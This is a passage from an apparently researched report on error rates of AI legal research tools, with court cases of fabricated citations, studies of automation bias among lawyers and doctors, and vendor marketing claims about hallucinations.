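Martínez worried that an inflated score would lead lawyers, and people without a lawyer, to trust these tools with work they could not do. This is plausible. The legal press gave the result plenty of attention, sometimes without the qualifications. JD Supra, which publishes articles for lawyers, carried one that put GPT-4's score in the 90th percentile without qualification. A lawyer who believed that might well have concluded that the model knew more law than most colleagues.

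The coverage was also unclear about which program had passed. The ABA Journal headline *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* credits ChatGPT. In the study, the program called ChatGPT scored 213, 47 points below the lowest pass mark in the country. A lawyer who read the headline and opened a version of ChatGPT running on the older model would have been relying on a program that had failed the exam.

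But publicity shows only that lawyers could have heard about the score. It is much harder to show that the score changed what they did. Vendors thought it was worth advertising, and in Casetext's announcement Arredondo said that GPT-4 heralded "a new age in the practice of law". But Casetext had launched CoCounsel before it published the result, so the published score cannot have prompted the launch, though it may have helped later sales. The improvement in the model that raised the exam score also made the products better, and lawyers who tried them may have been responding to that. Separating the two effects would require knowing why particular firms bought a tool, or whether lawyers who had heard of the score checked their drafts less than lawyers who hadn't.

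Lawyers also may not have needed an exam result to encourage them to use language models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Katz and colleagues cite reports that it had over 100 million users within its first 100 days, which ended just before OpenAI released GPT-4. The program those people were using could not pass the bar exam. GPT-4's score may have made some lawyers more confident in a tool they already used.

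## Measuring how often AI tools get the law wrong

Researchers measure how often AI tools get the law wrong by giving them legal work and checking the answers against real cases and statutes. Tests published since early 2024 report headline error rates from 88% down to 0.2%. Models improved a great deal over that time, but their progress explains only part of the spread. The tests also differ in what counts as an error, what the tool has to do, whether it can search, and how a refusal to answer is scored.

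### Recalling cases from memory

In the best-known early test, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked general-purpose models to answer questions about federal court cases from memory. According to Lou and Shin's *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 88%.

One task gave a model the citation and year of a decision and asked for its main holding. To mark the answers without reading every case, Dahl and colleagues compared two answers to the same question and counted a hallucination when they disagreed, since conflicting accounts of a holding cannot both be right. This method misses errors when the model gives the same wrong account twice. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers by hand against Westlaw, favouring ones that had passed the original test. Of the 300, 115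 had passed, but only 42 were correct. The error rate in this sample was therefore 86%, compared with 62% under the original method.

Few lawyers could state a case's holding from its volume and page number either, although they would know that they couldn't. Models do much better on an easier version of the task. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models only a case's citation and asked them to pick its holding from five options. The strongest got about three in four right, compared with one in five by guessing. Some of the improvement is probably real, because Demir's models were mostly newer, but recognising a holding is also easier than writing one out. The best models do better still when they can read the whole opinion, as in the test by Demir and Canbaz (see Section 1).

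### Testing legal research products

Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested products that use retrieval-augmented generation. They wrote about 200 questions and, as Demir notes, registered the design in advance, which kept them from adjusting it once they had seen the answers. Some were ordinary research questions, while others rested on a false premise. For example, they asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, in which she had actually joined the majority. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

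By that measure, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, without search, hallucinated on 43%, compared with 58% in the earlier test. Most of that difference probably comes from the questions and scoring rather than the model.

A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, but it failed to give a full answer to more than 60% of them. Lexis+ AI answered 65% correctly, so about one in five of its full answers was false, compared with more than two in five for the Practical Law tool. Two products with the same overall hallucination rate can therefore differ by a factor of two in how often their full answers are false, so a lawyer can't judge how far to trust an answer from the overall rate alone.

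Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, disputed the results. The first version of the study covered only its Practical Law tool, because the researchers had no access to the Westlaw one. The company objected that the Practical Law tool was the wrong product for such questions, then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which did worse. The company replied that about 90% of answers were accurate in its own testing and that customers rarely ask questions like the ones in the study. LexisNexis said its promise of hallucination-free results covered only linked citations, which lead to real documents.

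The complaint about the questions is partly fair, because a test with many trick questions will produce more errors than a normal day's research. But lawyers do ask questions with false premises without meaning to, as Park's lawyer did when she looked for a case she was sure must exist (see Section 1). And 90% accuracy, on questions the vendor chose, still means one wrong answer in ten.

Lawyers have also misread the result as worse than it is. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Courts Send Clear Message AI Shortcuts Have Serious Consequences*, warns that one in five citations from these tools may be fabricated. The 17% and 33% are shares of answers, not of citations, and they include answers that cite real cases for the wrong point. If a fifth of all citations were fabricated, an answer with five citations would contain at least one fake about two-thirds of the time, far above any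 rate Magesh and colleagues found. Their figures describe products from 2024 and are now mainly useful as history.

### Counting fabricated citations in whole documents

Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested models on drafting legal documents rather than answering questions, because documents are what get lawyers into trouble. They collected court filings that contained AI-invented citations and worked backwards to 92 prompts that could have produced them. One prompt is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff pay the court's filing fee. It contains a numbered list of the plaintiff's reasons, including that the money in a joint bank account goes on household expenses for a family of five, and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

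The researchers gave the same prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, which came out in late 2025. Each had been the default model on the free version of the ChatGPT website. The resulting documents contained over 8,000 case citations, or roughly eleven per document. They looked up every citation in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive of American court opinions. They counted a citation as fabricated if no such case existed, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and page to another.

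The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the early GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Newer models also put more citations in each document, so the number of fabricated citations to catch grew faster than the rate.

These figures leave out real cases that the model cited for a point they don't support, so the share of bad citations was higher. In other ways the experiment may overstate the problem for a practising lawyer today. The prompts came from filings in which AI had already gone wrong, and those were probably harder for a model than the average brief. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson for a wider audience, limits its conclusion to free and low-cost models. All eight models came from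 one company, and the newest is now a year old. Their account of the experiment doesn't mention web search. If the models worked without it, a user with search switched on would probably see fewer invented citations.

The experiment is good evidence of what ChatGPT gave people without a subscription up to late 2025, and against assuming that each new model will invent fewer cases than the last. It is weak evidence about the best models of December 2026.

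### From the rate per citation to the risk per brief

A rate of 1.23% sounds reassuring, but a single fake case in a brief is enough to bring a penalty. If each of n citations has the same chance p of being fabricated, and the errors are independent, the chance that a brief contains at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

A brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fabricated case at the GPT-4o rate, 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate and over 99% at the old GPT-3.5 rate. For 95% of such briefs to be free of fabricated cases, the model could invent no more than about one citation in 390.

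The errors are probably not independent. On a well-known point, a model can draw on famous cases and may get every citation right. On a point with little or no authority, it may invent several citations in a row. Suppose that the model invents 1% of citations in four briefs out of five, and 29% in the fifth, which concerns an obscure point. The average is still about 6.6%, and the average brief still contains 1.3 fabricated citations. But only 35% of briefs now contain at least one, instead of 74%, because the fabricated citations are concentrated in fewer briefs. The 74% is therefore best read as a high estimate.

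Because fake citations cluster, finding one should also make a lawyer more suspicious of the rest of the brief. In this example, if a lawyer checks one citation at random and finds that it doesn't exist, the chance that the brief is one of the bad ones rises from 20% to 88%. The *Fletcher* brief, with its 16 invented quotations, was presumably a case of similar clustering.

A law firm can use the same arithmetic to test a tool on its own work. If the tool drafts five briefs and the firm finds nothing wrong with any of their 100 citations, the result is encouraging, but a tool that invents 3% of its citations would pass this test about one time in twenty. That tool would put at least one fake citation into 46% of 20-citation briefs. To rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence, the firm would need to check about 300 citations and find no errors. If errors cluster, it would need more citations,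 drawn from many different kinds of case.

### The 2026 models, with and without search

The closest thing to an up-to-date test is *NitiBench+* (2026), which put questions about Thai law to 33 models and checked every statute section they cited. It counted a citation as hallucinated if the law was not in the statute book or had no such section.

Without search, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra invented only 0.2% of the sections they cited. At that rate, about 4% of documents with 20 citations would contain at least one invented citation. Other current models did much worse. GLM 5.3 Flash, an open Chinese model, invented 14.9%, and a version with extra legal training invented 11.1%. Most of the invented citations in the study named laws that do not exist, and most of those came from two small models, so an average across all 33 models would be misleading.

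With a search tool, the rate for all 13 proprietary models fell to zero or close to it. Several small models still invented between 2% and 24%, and these were the ones that rarely or never used the tool. A lawyer therefore has to know that the model actually searched before writing the answer, not only that it had access to search.

These figures don't carry over directly to American briefs, because court decisions seem to be much harder for models to cite than statutes. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports hallucination rates for both from the same essays. An annotator checked every mention of a law or precedent and marked it as a hallucination if, among other things, it misquoted the source. The rate was 14.8% for laws and 66.9% for precedents. The gap may be smaller in the United States, because American courts rely more on precedent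 than Japanese courts do and models have presumably seen more American decisions.

No comparable count seems to have been published for the flagship models of 2026 on American case law. Based on the Thai results, the best of them probably invent far fewer than 6.57% of their citations when search is on. But the count covers only whether the cited section exists. It doesn't measure how often a real case fails to support the sentence it is cited for, and search does less to prevent that error.

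### Whether the tool admits that it found nothing

Most legal tests give the model a question that has an answer, but in legal research there often isn't one. Demir tested what models do when there is no answer, using 5,314 passages from American court opinions. In each passage, the court cites a case and sums up its holding in brackets. The test removes the summary and offers five real holdings, one of which is correct. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 passages replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

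In one of those passages, a court refuses to introduce a remedy that looks better only in hindsight. With the correct holding removed, all six text-writing models in the study chose a plausible but wrong one, about claims that a party had raised too late.

| Model | Correct overall | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78.4% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
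| Jev 1.14 | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62.1% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 56.5% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev, from TypeSafe, is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Its overall score is almost the same as GPT-6 Luna's, but its mistakes are split very differently. Based on the percentages, GPT-6 Luna picked a wrong holding about 1,900 times and chose "none" needlessly about 100 times, while Jev made each mistake about 960 times.

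Which is better depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary trip to the library. Demir proposes to score a tool by

$$\text{cost} = k \times \text{wrong citations} + \text{needless abstentions}$$

where k is the cost of a wrong citation relative to a needless abstention. With k = 1 the two models are nearly level, at about 2,000 for GPT-6 Luna and 1,900 for Jev. With k = 5, GPT-6 Luna's cost is about 9,700 and Jev's about 5,800. Nobody has measured k for legal work, as Demir concedes, but for a court filing it is surely well above 1. A needless abstention costs a lawyer some research time, while a wrong citation can end in a sanction.

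The models tested were mostly small, cheap ones on low reasoning settings, and they had to reply with a single letter. A flagship model allowed to explain its uncertainty might well do better. Even so, a vendor that reports only accuracy omits a number that lawyers need.

Most legal benchmarks, like the bar exam, pose questions that are better prepared than those clients bring. Lou and Shin point out that in a typical benchmark question, someone with legal training has already organized the facts and removed the irrelevant ones. They cite research in which models given incomplete instructions silently assumed the missing details 41.1% of the time. A lawyer who prepares the facts carefully may get results close to the benchmark, but a self-represented litigant probably won't, because they may not know which facts matter.

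### Trials of AI-assisted legal work

These error rates don't measure whether lawyers do better or worse work with a tool than without it. To measure that, researchers need to compare people who have the tool with people who don't.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI assistance in legal work. Law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and the graders did not know who had used it. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but their work was only slightly better, and not on every task.

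A second trial tested two newer kinds of tool. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, compared Vincent AI, a legal research product that uses retrieval, with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, describes the design. The researchers recruited 127 students from the universities of Michigan and Minnesota and gave each of them six tasks, such as writing a legal memo, emailing a client and drafting a contract. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent and two with o1-preview, in a random arrangement. (The software company Clio, in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, puts the number of students at 137. Clio now sells Vincent.)

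Students with AI did considerably better work on four of the six tasks. Their litigation work accounted for most of the improvements, and their contract drafting did not improve. In the published version, Schwarcz and colleagues report productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. The reasoning model o1-preview added depth to the legal analysis on three tasks.

The results on hallucinations are the most relevant to court filings. Work done with o1-preview contained more hallucinations than work done with Vincent, which contained about as many as the work of students without AI. vLex, which makes Vincent, reported as its headline finding in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that the tool produced "even fewer than humans". Needham's "about the same" is the safer reading because it comes from the university rather than the vendor, though the university also had an interest in promoting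 its professors' work.

This is encouraging evidence for retrieval, and the trial rightly measured the work people hand in after using a tool and correcting any errors they caught. It is a limited guide to legal practice, though, because the participants were students and the tools date from 2024. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and both tool makers provided free access. A lawyer facing a deadline that night also has more reason to trust a draft than a student in an experiment does.

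Schwarcz has since worked on a trial of how students perform after losing access to AI. In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast episode, he explains that students who had used AI early in a piece of work did better later without it, which surprised the researchers. This result counts against the worry that using these tools necessarily weakens a lawyer's own analysis, though the episode also covers risks in using AI to revise a draft.

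Harvey's longer assignments (see Section 2) are a tougher test of the tools. But Harvey sells legal AI tools itself, and an average score on its assignments is a poor substitute for a count of false citations, because a draft can earn most of the points and still cite a case that does not exist.

### Court filings traced to legal research products

Lawyers who said they used a legal research product have submitted fabricated citations to courts. Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-invented material lists CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's AI assistant, as the tool used in two cases from the spring of 2026. In *United States v. Farris*, which the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states decided on 3 April, the problems were an invented piece of legal commentary and two false quotations. In *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, an Alabama case of 31 March,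 they were a fabricated case, a misrepresented one and an overturned one. Retrieval would be expected to prevent the invented sources but not the other errors.

In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed another set of filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia*. According to Demir, the person who wrote the filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

Cases like these don't provide enough information to calculate an error rate. Nobody outside the companies knows how many briefs lawyers have drafted with CoCounsel, and the ones without errors don't produce court orders. Charlotin could not name the tool used in most of the cases in his database. Where a tool is named, the only source may be the lawyer facing a penalty.

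The source of a citation error can be hard to establish, as in *Hill v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco. A junior lawyer cited "South Pointe Wholesale, Inc. v. Vilardi" as a New York decision of May 2017. A real decision has that name and year, but it comes from Kentucky and has a different date, docket number and Westlaw number. In a written statement, the lawyer suggested that Westlaw's copying function might have picked up the wrong details. At the hearing, she testified that she had used CoCounsel, which her firm was trying for the first time, and suggested that something had gone wrong when she pasted the citation into the brief.

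In his September 2025 order in *Hill v. Workday*, Judge Peter Kang found these explanations improbable because a copying mistake was unlikely to change so many parts of a citation at once. He thought the citation had the hallmarks of an AI hallucination. But he declined to decide whether it came from CoCounsel, another AI tool or a pasting error, because the lawyer should have checked it in any case, and that was enough to decide on a penalty. Kang's standing order tells lawyers who use AI to keep records, such as their prompts, which could help identify the source of such errors in future cases.

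His second order in *Hill v. Workday*, from April 2026, concerned the lawyer's supervisor and was more definite about the cause. Kang wrote that the fake citation was "caused in part by use of AI" and referred to errors resulting from the junior lawyer's use of the tool. He did not explain how CoCounsel could have produced the citation. The supervisor said that he had read Thomson Reuters's disclaimer about the tool's accuracy and that a sales representative had told him there was "no way" it could hallucinate.

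## Why lawyers file AI drafts without checking them

The supervisor in *Hill v. Workday* told the court that he had trusted a legal research product and the person who sold it. Other lawyers have blamed deadlines, paralegals, a bereavement and malware. All of them faced a possible penalty when they explained themselves, so their accounts are better evidence of what they failed to do than of why they failed to do it. Experiments on how people handle AI advice are more reliable evidence of the reasons, although few participants were lawyers or law students.

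### What lawyers have told judges

In September 2025, the technology news site 404 Media published a collection of these explanations, *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. Its reporters started from Charlotin's database and pulled court records for dozens of American cases in which a lawyer had offered a formal explanation or apology.

Most often, the lawyers blamed someone who had helped with the draft. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal without pay realized he lacked appellate experience and hired a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief. He read the draft but not the cases it cited. A Hawaii lawyer had paid another lawyer by the day to write a brief and wasn't sure whether that lawyer had used AI. In New York, a lawyer whose husband had recently died filed a clerk's draft without checking the citations. The clerk said she had researched the issue on Google, and she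 may not have realized that this could involve AI. Google shows AI-written summaries with its search results, and these can describe cases that do not exist, according to *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a post by Midwest Frontier AI, a consultancy that trains lawyers.

Other lawyers said they did not know that a language model could invent sources. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California lawyer used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and filed an opening brief in which nearly all the legal quotations were fake. He told the court that he had not checked the quotations against a more reliable source because he was unaware of the problem. Another lawyer, whose brief relied on four cases that did not exist as he described them, told the judge "I didn't think that the citation was wrong", according to PC Gamer's *Judge sends hangdog lawyer to AI school*.

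Lack of time is also a common explanation. An Indiana lawyer said that a three-day deadline had left him unable to review his paralegal's draft carefully. Lawyers in Michigan were preparing about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline when their internet connection failed. They said that in the confusion they missed incorrect bracketed text that AI had added to five cases. Liu and colleagues list three more cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time.

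Some lawyers trusted AI tools sold under legal brands. A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations with Westlaw Precision, which includes AI-assisted research, instead of Westlaw's ordinary database. The *Iovino Response to Show Cause Order*, filed in 2024, blames a lawyer's "good-faith reliance" on generative AI in paid subscriptions that included Westlaw and Lexis. Lawyers are increasingly naming the product they hold responsible, according to Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase*.

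A few lawyers blamed a tool meant only to improve their writing. One in Washington took cases and quotations from Lexis's AI product, edited the brief with Grammarly and ProWritingAid, and claimed not to have noticed that the brief had gained new quotations and a nonexistent case. Legal Newsline reports that the lawyer in *Fletcher* first denied using AI, then said she had used it only to clean up her prose. This can happen in principle, because an editing tool built on a language model writes new text and can change a quotation while tidying the sentence around it.

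### How far to believe the explanations

Nearly all of these lawyers admit that they did not read the cases they cited. This is believable because they are admitting to a breach of duty, but there is more reason to doubt their explanations for it.

The Fifth Circuit (2026), the appeals court in *Fletcher*, rejected the lawyer's claim to have used AI to clean up prose. It found that AI had drafted a substantial part, if not all, of the brief and that the lawyer had not been forthcoming. Two other lawyers said they had filed the wrong draft. Judge Wang rejected one account, Michigan Public (2025) reports, and noted that the lawyer admitted using AI only when she asked him directly. The other lawyer denied using AI at all and said the computer holding the draft had since malfunctioned. The justices didn't believe him and referred him for discipline, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station.

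Ignorance is a particularly weak explanation for a repeat offence. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite another invented case. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, a justice pointed out that the lawyer had cited more invented cases at the end of the sentence right after that promise.

Judges can confirm some of the facts in these accounts, such as a deadline or a death in the family, but they can't easily confirm that the deadline stopped the lawyer from reading. Even a frank apology calls for some caution, because a well-advised lawyer has good reason to sound candid. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent American cases and found that serious consequences were more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations or shifted blame. The Hawaii lawyer was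 blunter outside court, telling 404 Media that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it is only a problem for those who get caught.

### Who the lawyers are

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers in 114 American cases from Charlotin's database. The court orders date from June 2023 to early October 2025. In each case, the court or the opposing lawyer suspected or showed that AI had caused errors in a lawyer's filing. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the total below is 129.

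| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government office | 2 | 1.6% |

The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcies that don't fit either category. Only 34 cases named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Claude in five. Some cases named several tools, so there were 47 mentions in total. Ten of these were products from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis.

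Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, all of them in solo or small practices. One, who worked in family courts, appeared in four cases within 30 days.

These figures don't establish that lawyers in small practices are more careless. Pfefferkorn does not compare them with the share of lawyers, or of court filings, that come from small firms, and she describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices. If such firms file most briefs, they would file most of the bad ones even if they were no more careless than large firms. The sample also includes only errors that somebody noticed and that led to a court order. She sometimes had to guess whether a lawyer worked alone, but this is unlikely to matter much when nine in ten firms are small.

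Small firms are probably at higher risk. A large firm can have a junior lawyer check every citation in a partner's brief, while a lawyer working alone has nobody to catch mistakes. Pfefferkorn also points to heavy caseloads and limited support. But large firms file unchecked drafts too, and two of the firms in her sample have over 1,000 lawyers each.

### Why checking weakens as a tool improves

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other evidence shows that the aid is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning. Automation bias is narrower than over-reliance. A lawyer who never opens the cited cases has no contrary evidence to ignore, so many of the lawyers above were complacent rather than biased in this strict sense. But complacency and automation bias have similar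 causes, including a tool that is usually right.

Rare errors make checking feel pointless. A lawyer who checked citations one by one would find a fake, on average, after about four at the 25% rate of the old GPT-3.5 models (see Section 3), about 81 at the 1.23% rate of early GPT-4o, and 500 at the 0.2% rate of the best models on Thai statutes without search. Five hundred citations would fill 25 briefs with 20 citations each. Fakes also tend to cluster in a few briefs, so many lawyers would go even longer without seeing one. A lawyer who stops checking during such a run will notice no difference. Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that people who don't check never learn the truth, so they have no reason to question the tool.

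A better tool can therefore lead to more fakes in court, at least in theory. If a tool invents a share p of citations and the lawyer catches a share c of the fakes, the share of citations that reach the court as fakes is

$$p\,(1-c)$$

Suppose a tool invents 25% of its citations and a lawyer catches 99% of the fakes. Then 0.25% of the citations in the filed briefs are fake. If the lawyer switches to a tool that invents only 1%, checks less carefully, and catches half of the fakes, the figure doubles to 0.5%.

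Those catch rates are only illustrative, and the number of recorded court cases has recently fallen rather than risen. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He credits the fall largely to better models and tools. If he is right, tools have recently improved faster than checking has weakened, although courts may also be missing errors that are harder to spot.

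Correct citations also make false ones harder to catch. If one of a draft's 20 citations is fake, a lawyer who checks three at random will miss it 85% of the time and trust the draft more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how a reassuring start affected 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The AI was simulated and its error rate was high, so these results can't be used to predict how often a lawyer would miss a fake case. But they suggest that experience isn't enough protection.

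Language models may add another problem because their fabricated citations look right (see Section 1) and the argument around them reads smoothly. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, fluent, confident language could plausibly make automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it reviews tested this directly.

### Experiments with language models

The most relevant experiment with law students is fairly encouraging. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, gave 66 students debt collection files from Los Angeles. In a default judgment, the plaintiff wins because the defendant never responded, so court staff have to check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen group also saw recommendations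 from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, with supporting quotations from the files.

The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent about 26% less time on each requirement. They accepted some wrong recommendations in cases that students without AI had judged correctly, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

The experiment's conditions favoured careful checking, however. Checking was the whole task, the software had already confirmed that each quotation appeared in the file, and people could open the page with one click. To check a chatbot's draft, a lawyer has to stop writing, open another service and read a decision. The experiment is good evidence that people can supervise a language model when checking is quick and they have set aside time for it.

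Checking an AI's sources did not always stop doctors in one study from abandoning correct answers when the AI was wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians first answered questions about skin disease on their own. They then saw an AI answer with linked sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

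Those numbers are small, and misleading sources may have come up on harder questions. Applying the result to law is also an inference. But the situation closely resembles one in which a legal research tool cites a real case for a point the case doesn't support. The lawyer opens the link, finds a real decision on roughly the right subject, and stops worrying.

Other experiments bear on the lawyers' explanations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. One group could consult unaltered ChatGPT recommendations, and the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. Because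 only half the cases had flawed recommendations, the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial shows that people who have learned about hallucinations can still be misled, but it had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

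Specific warnings seem to help a little. Scientific American reports that Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries more often, but not its mathematics. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. This is weaker evidence, because people tend to overstate their good habits in surveys. Not knowing the risk may therefore partly explain why some lawyers didn't check their drafts, but knowing it would not have made all of them check.

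Lack of time seems to explain only part of why lawyers don't check AI drafts. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Across three experiments with over 1,300 participants, people accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. In one experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The limit lowered accuracy, but people still relied heavily on the assistant, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. When people were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback, they accepted wrong answers less often but still accepted some.

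*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found something similar among pathology experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This happened no more often under time pressure, though the errors were larger. But time limits in experiments like these mostly affect how hard people think about an answer in front of them. A lawyer with three days to write a brief may never open the cases, so the deadline could matter much more.

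At the end of the University of Minnesota experiment on whether AI use weakens later reasoning (see Section 3), about 100 law students had 20 minutes to revise a memo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weaker drafts often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Part of this pattern may be chance, since students who had done unusually well on the first draft would tend to score lower on the next one anyway, and no students revised without AI for comparison. Midwest Frontier AI reports that the researchers still advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or very short of time. Many of the lawyers in court records say they used it under those conditions.

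### What vendors promised

Lawyers who blame a legal AI tool often say they believed the vendor's marketing. Charlotin used archived web pages to check what the vendors had claimed, and published the results in June 2026 as *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* on the legal technology site LLRX.

| Vendor or product | Earlier claim | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Its "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" (2024) | The same post now says "Trustworthy"; later products promise to reduce hallucinations |
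| CoCounsel, under Casetext | It "does not make up facts" | Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext in 2023, tells users to verify everything |
| Vincent AI, from vLex | It would "ensure only real cases" appear (until mid-2024) | "Trust but verify" |
| CourtAid | It was "eliminating the potential for misinformation and hallucination" (2023) | Not repeated, though the old post is still online |
| Harvey | Little sign that it ever promised this | Published a hallucination benchmark in 2024 |

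Charlotin found that most of the main vendors had overclaimed, though they had been somewhat more cautious than he expected. He had thought they would promise no hallucinations and then back down. Thomson Reuters, for example, wrote that Westlaw Precision avoids hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's own content, but told lawyers in the same piece to check the sources. Charlotin looked only at written material, and salespeople may have gone further, as the supervisor in *Hill v. Workday* said one had.

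At least one lawyer quoted the Lexis promise to a court as a reason for relying on the product, and the court imposed a $3,500 fine. A busy reader could easily miss that the promise covered only linked citations (see Section 3). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024, preprint) quotes a version of the promise that includes the figure "100%".

Another lawyer told a court that horror stories about invented cases had made them hesitant to use AI, until the company behind a drafting tool called Eve gave presentations about safeguards that would "minimize" hallucinations. That is a much more modest claim than "hallucination-free", and Eve's website recommended verification, but the lawyer still relied on the tool. This suggests that even accurate marketing can make a lawyer less careful, although a lawyer facing a penalty also has a reason to blame the vendor.

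Vendors now use the sanctions to sell their products. Thomson Reuters' *Lessons learned from infamous ChatGPT lawyers* recommends "professional-grade AI" to small firms, though it also notes that courts increasingly require lawyers to verify citations. In *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?*, Smyth (2026), the general counsel of LexisNexis's legal business, argues that lawyers should ask which AI they can trust in court. The advice is reasonable, but a lawyer could take it to mean that buying the right tool replaces reading the cases. The Louisiana lawyer who checked her citations with an AI-assisted product seems to have made a similar mistake.

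However, marketing by legal vendors can explain only a minority of the known cases. About half of the cases where the tool is identified involve ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell mainly as a legal research service.

### Old habits or a new kind of failure?

One view is that these lawyers would have been careless even without AI. Looking up an invented case reveals that it does not exist, whichever tool produced the citation, so a lawyer who files one has skipped a basic part of the job. The Florida lawyer who filed a paralegal's brief without reading its authorities would presumably have done the same in 2019. The repeat offenders are hard to explain in any other way. Most lawyers who use AI never appear in the database. A commentary in Fortune (2025) calls the court cases outliers, and Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

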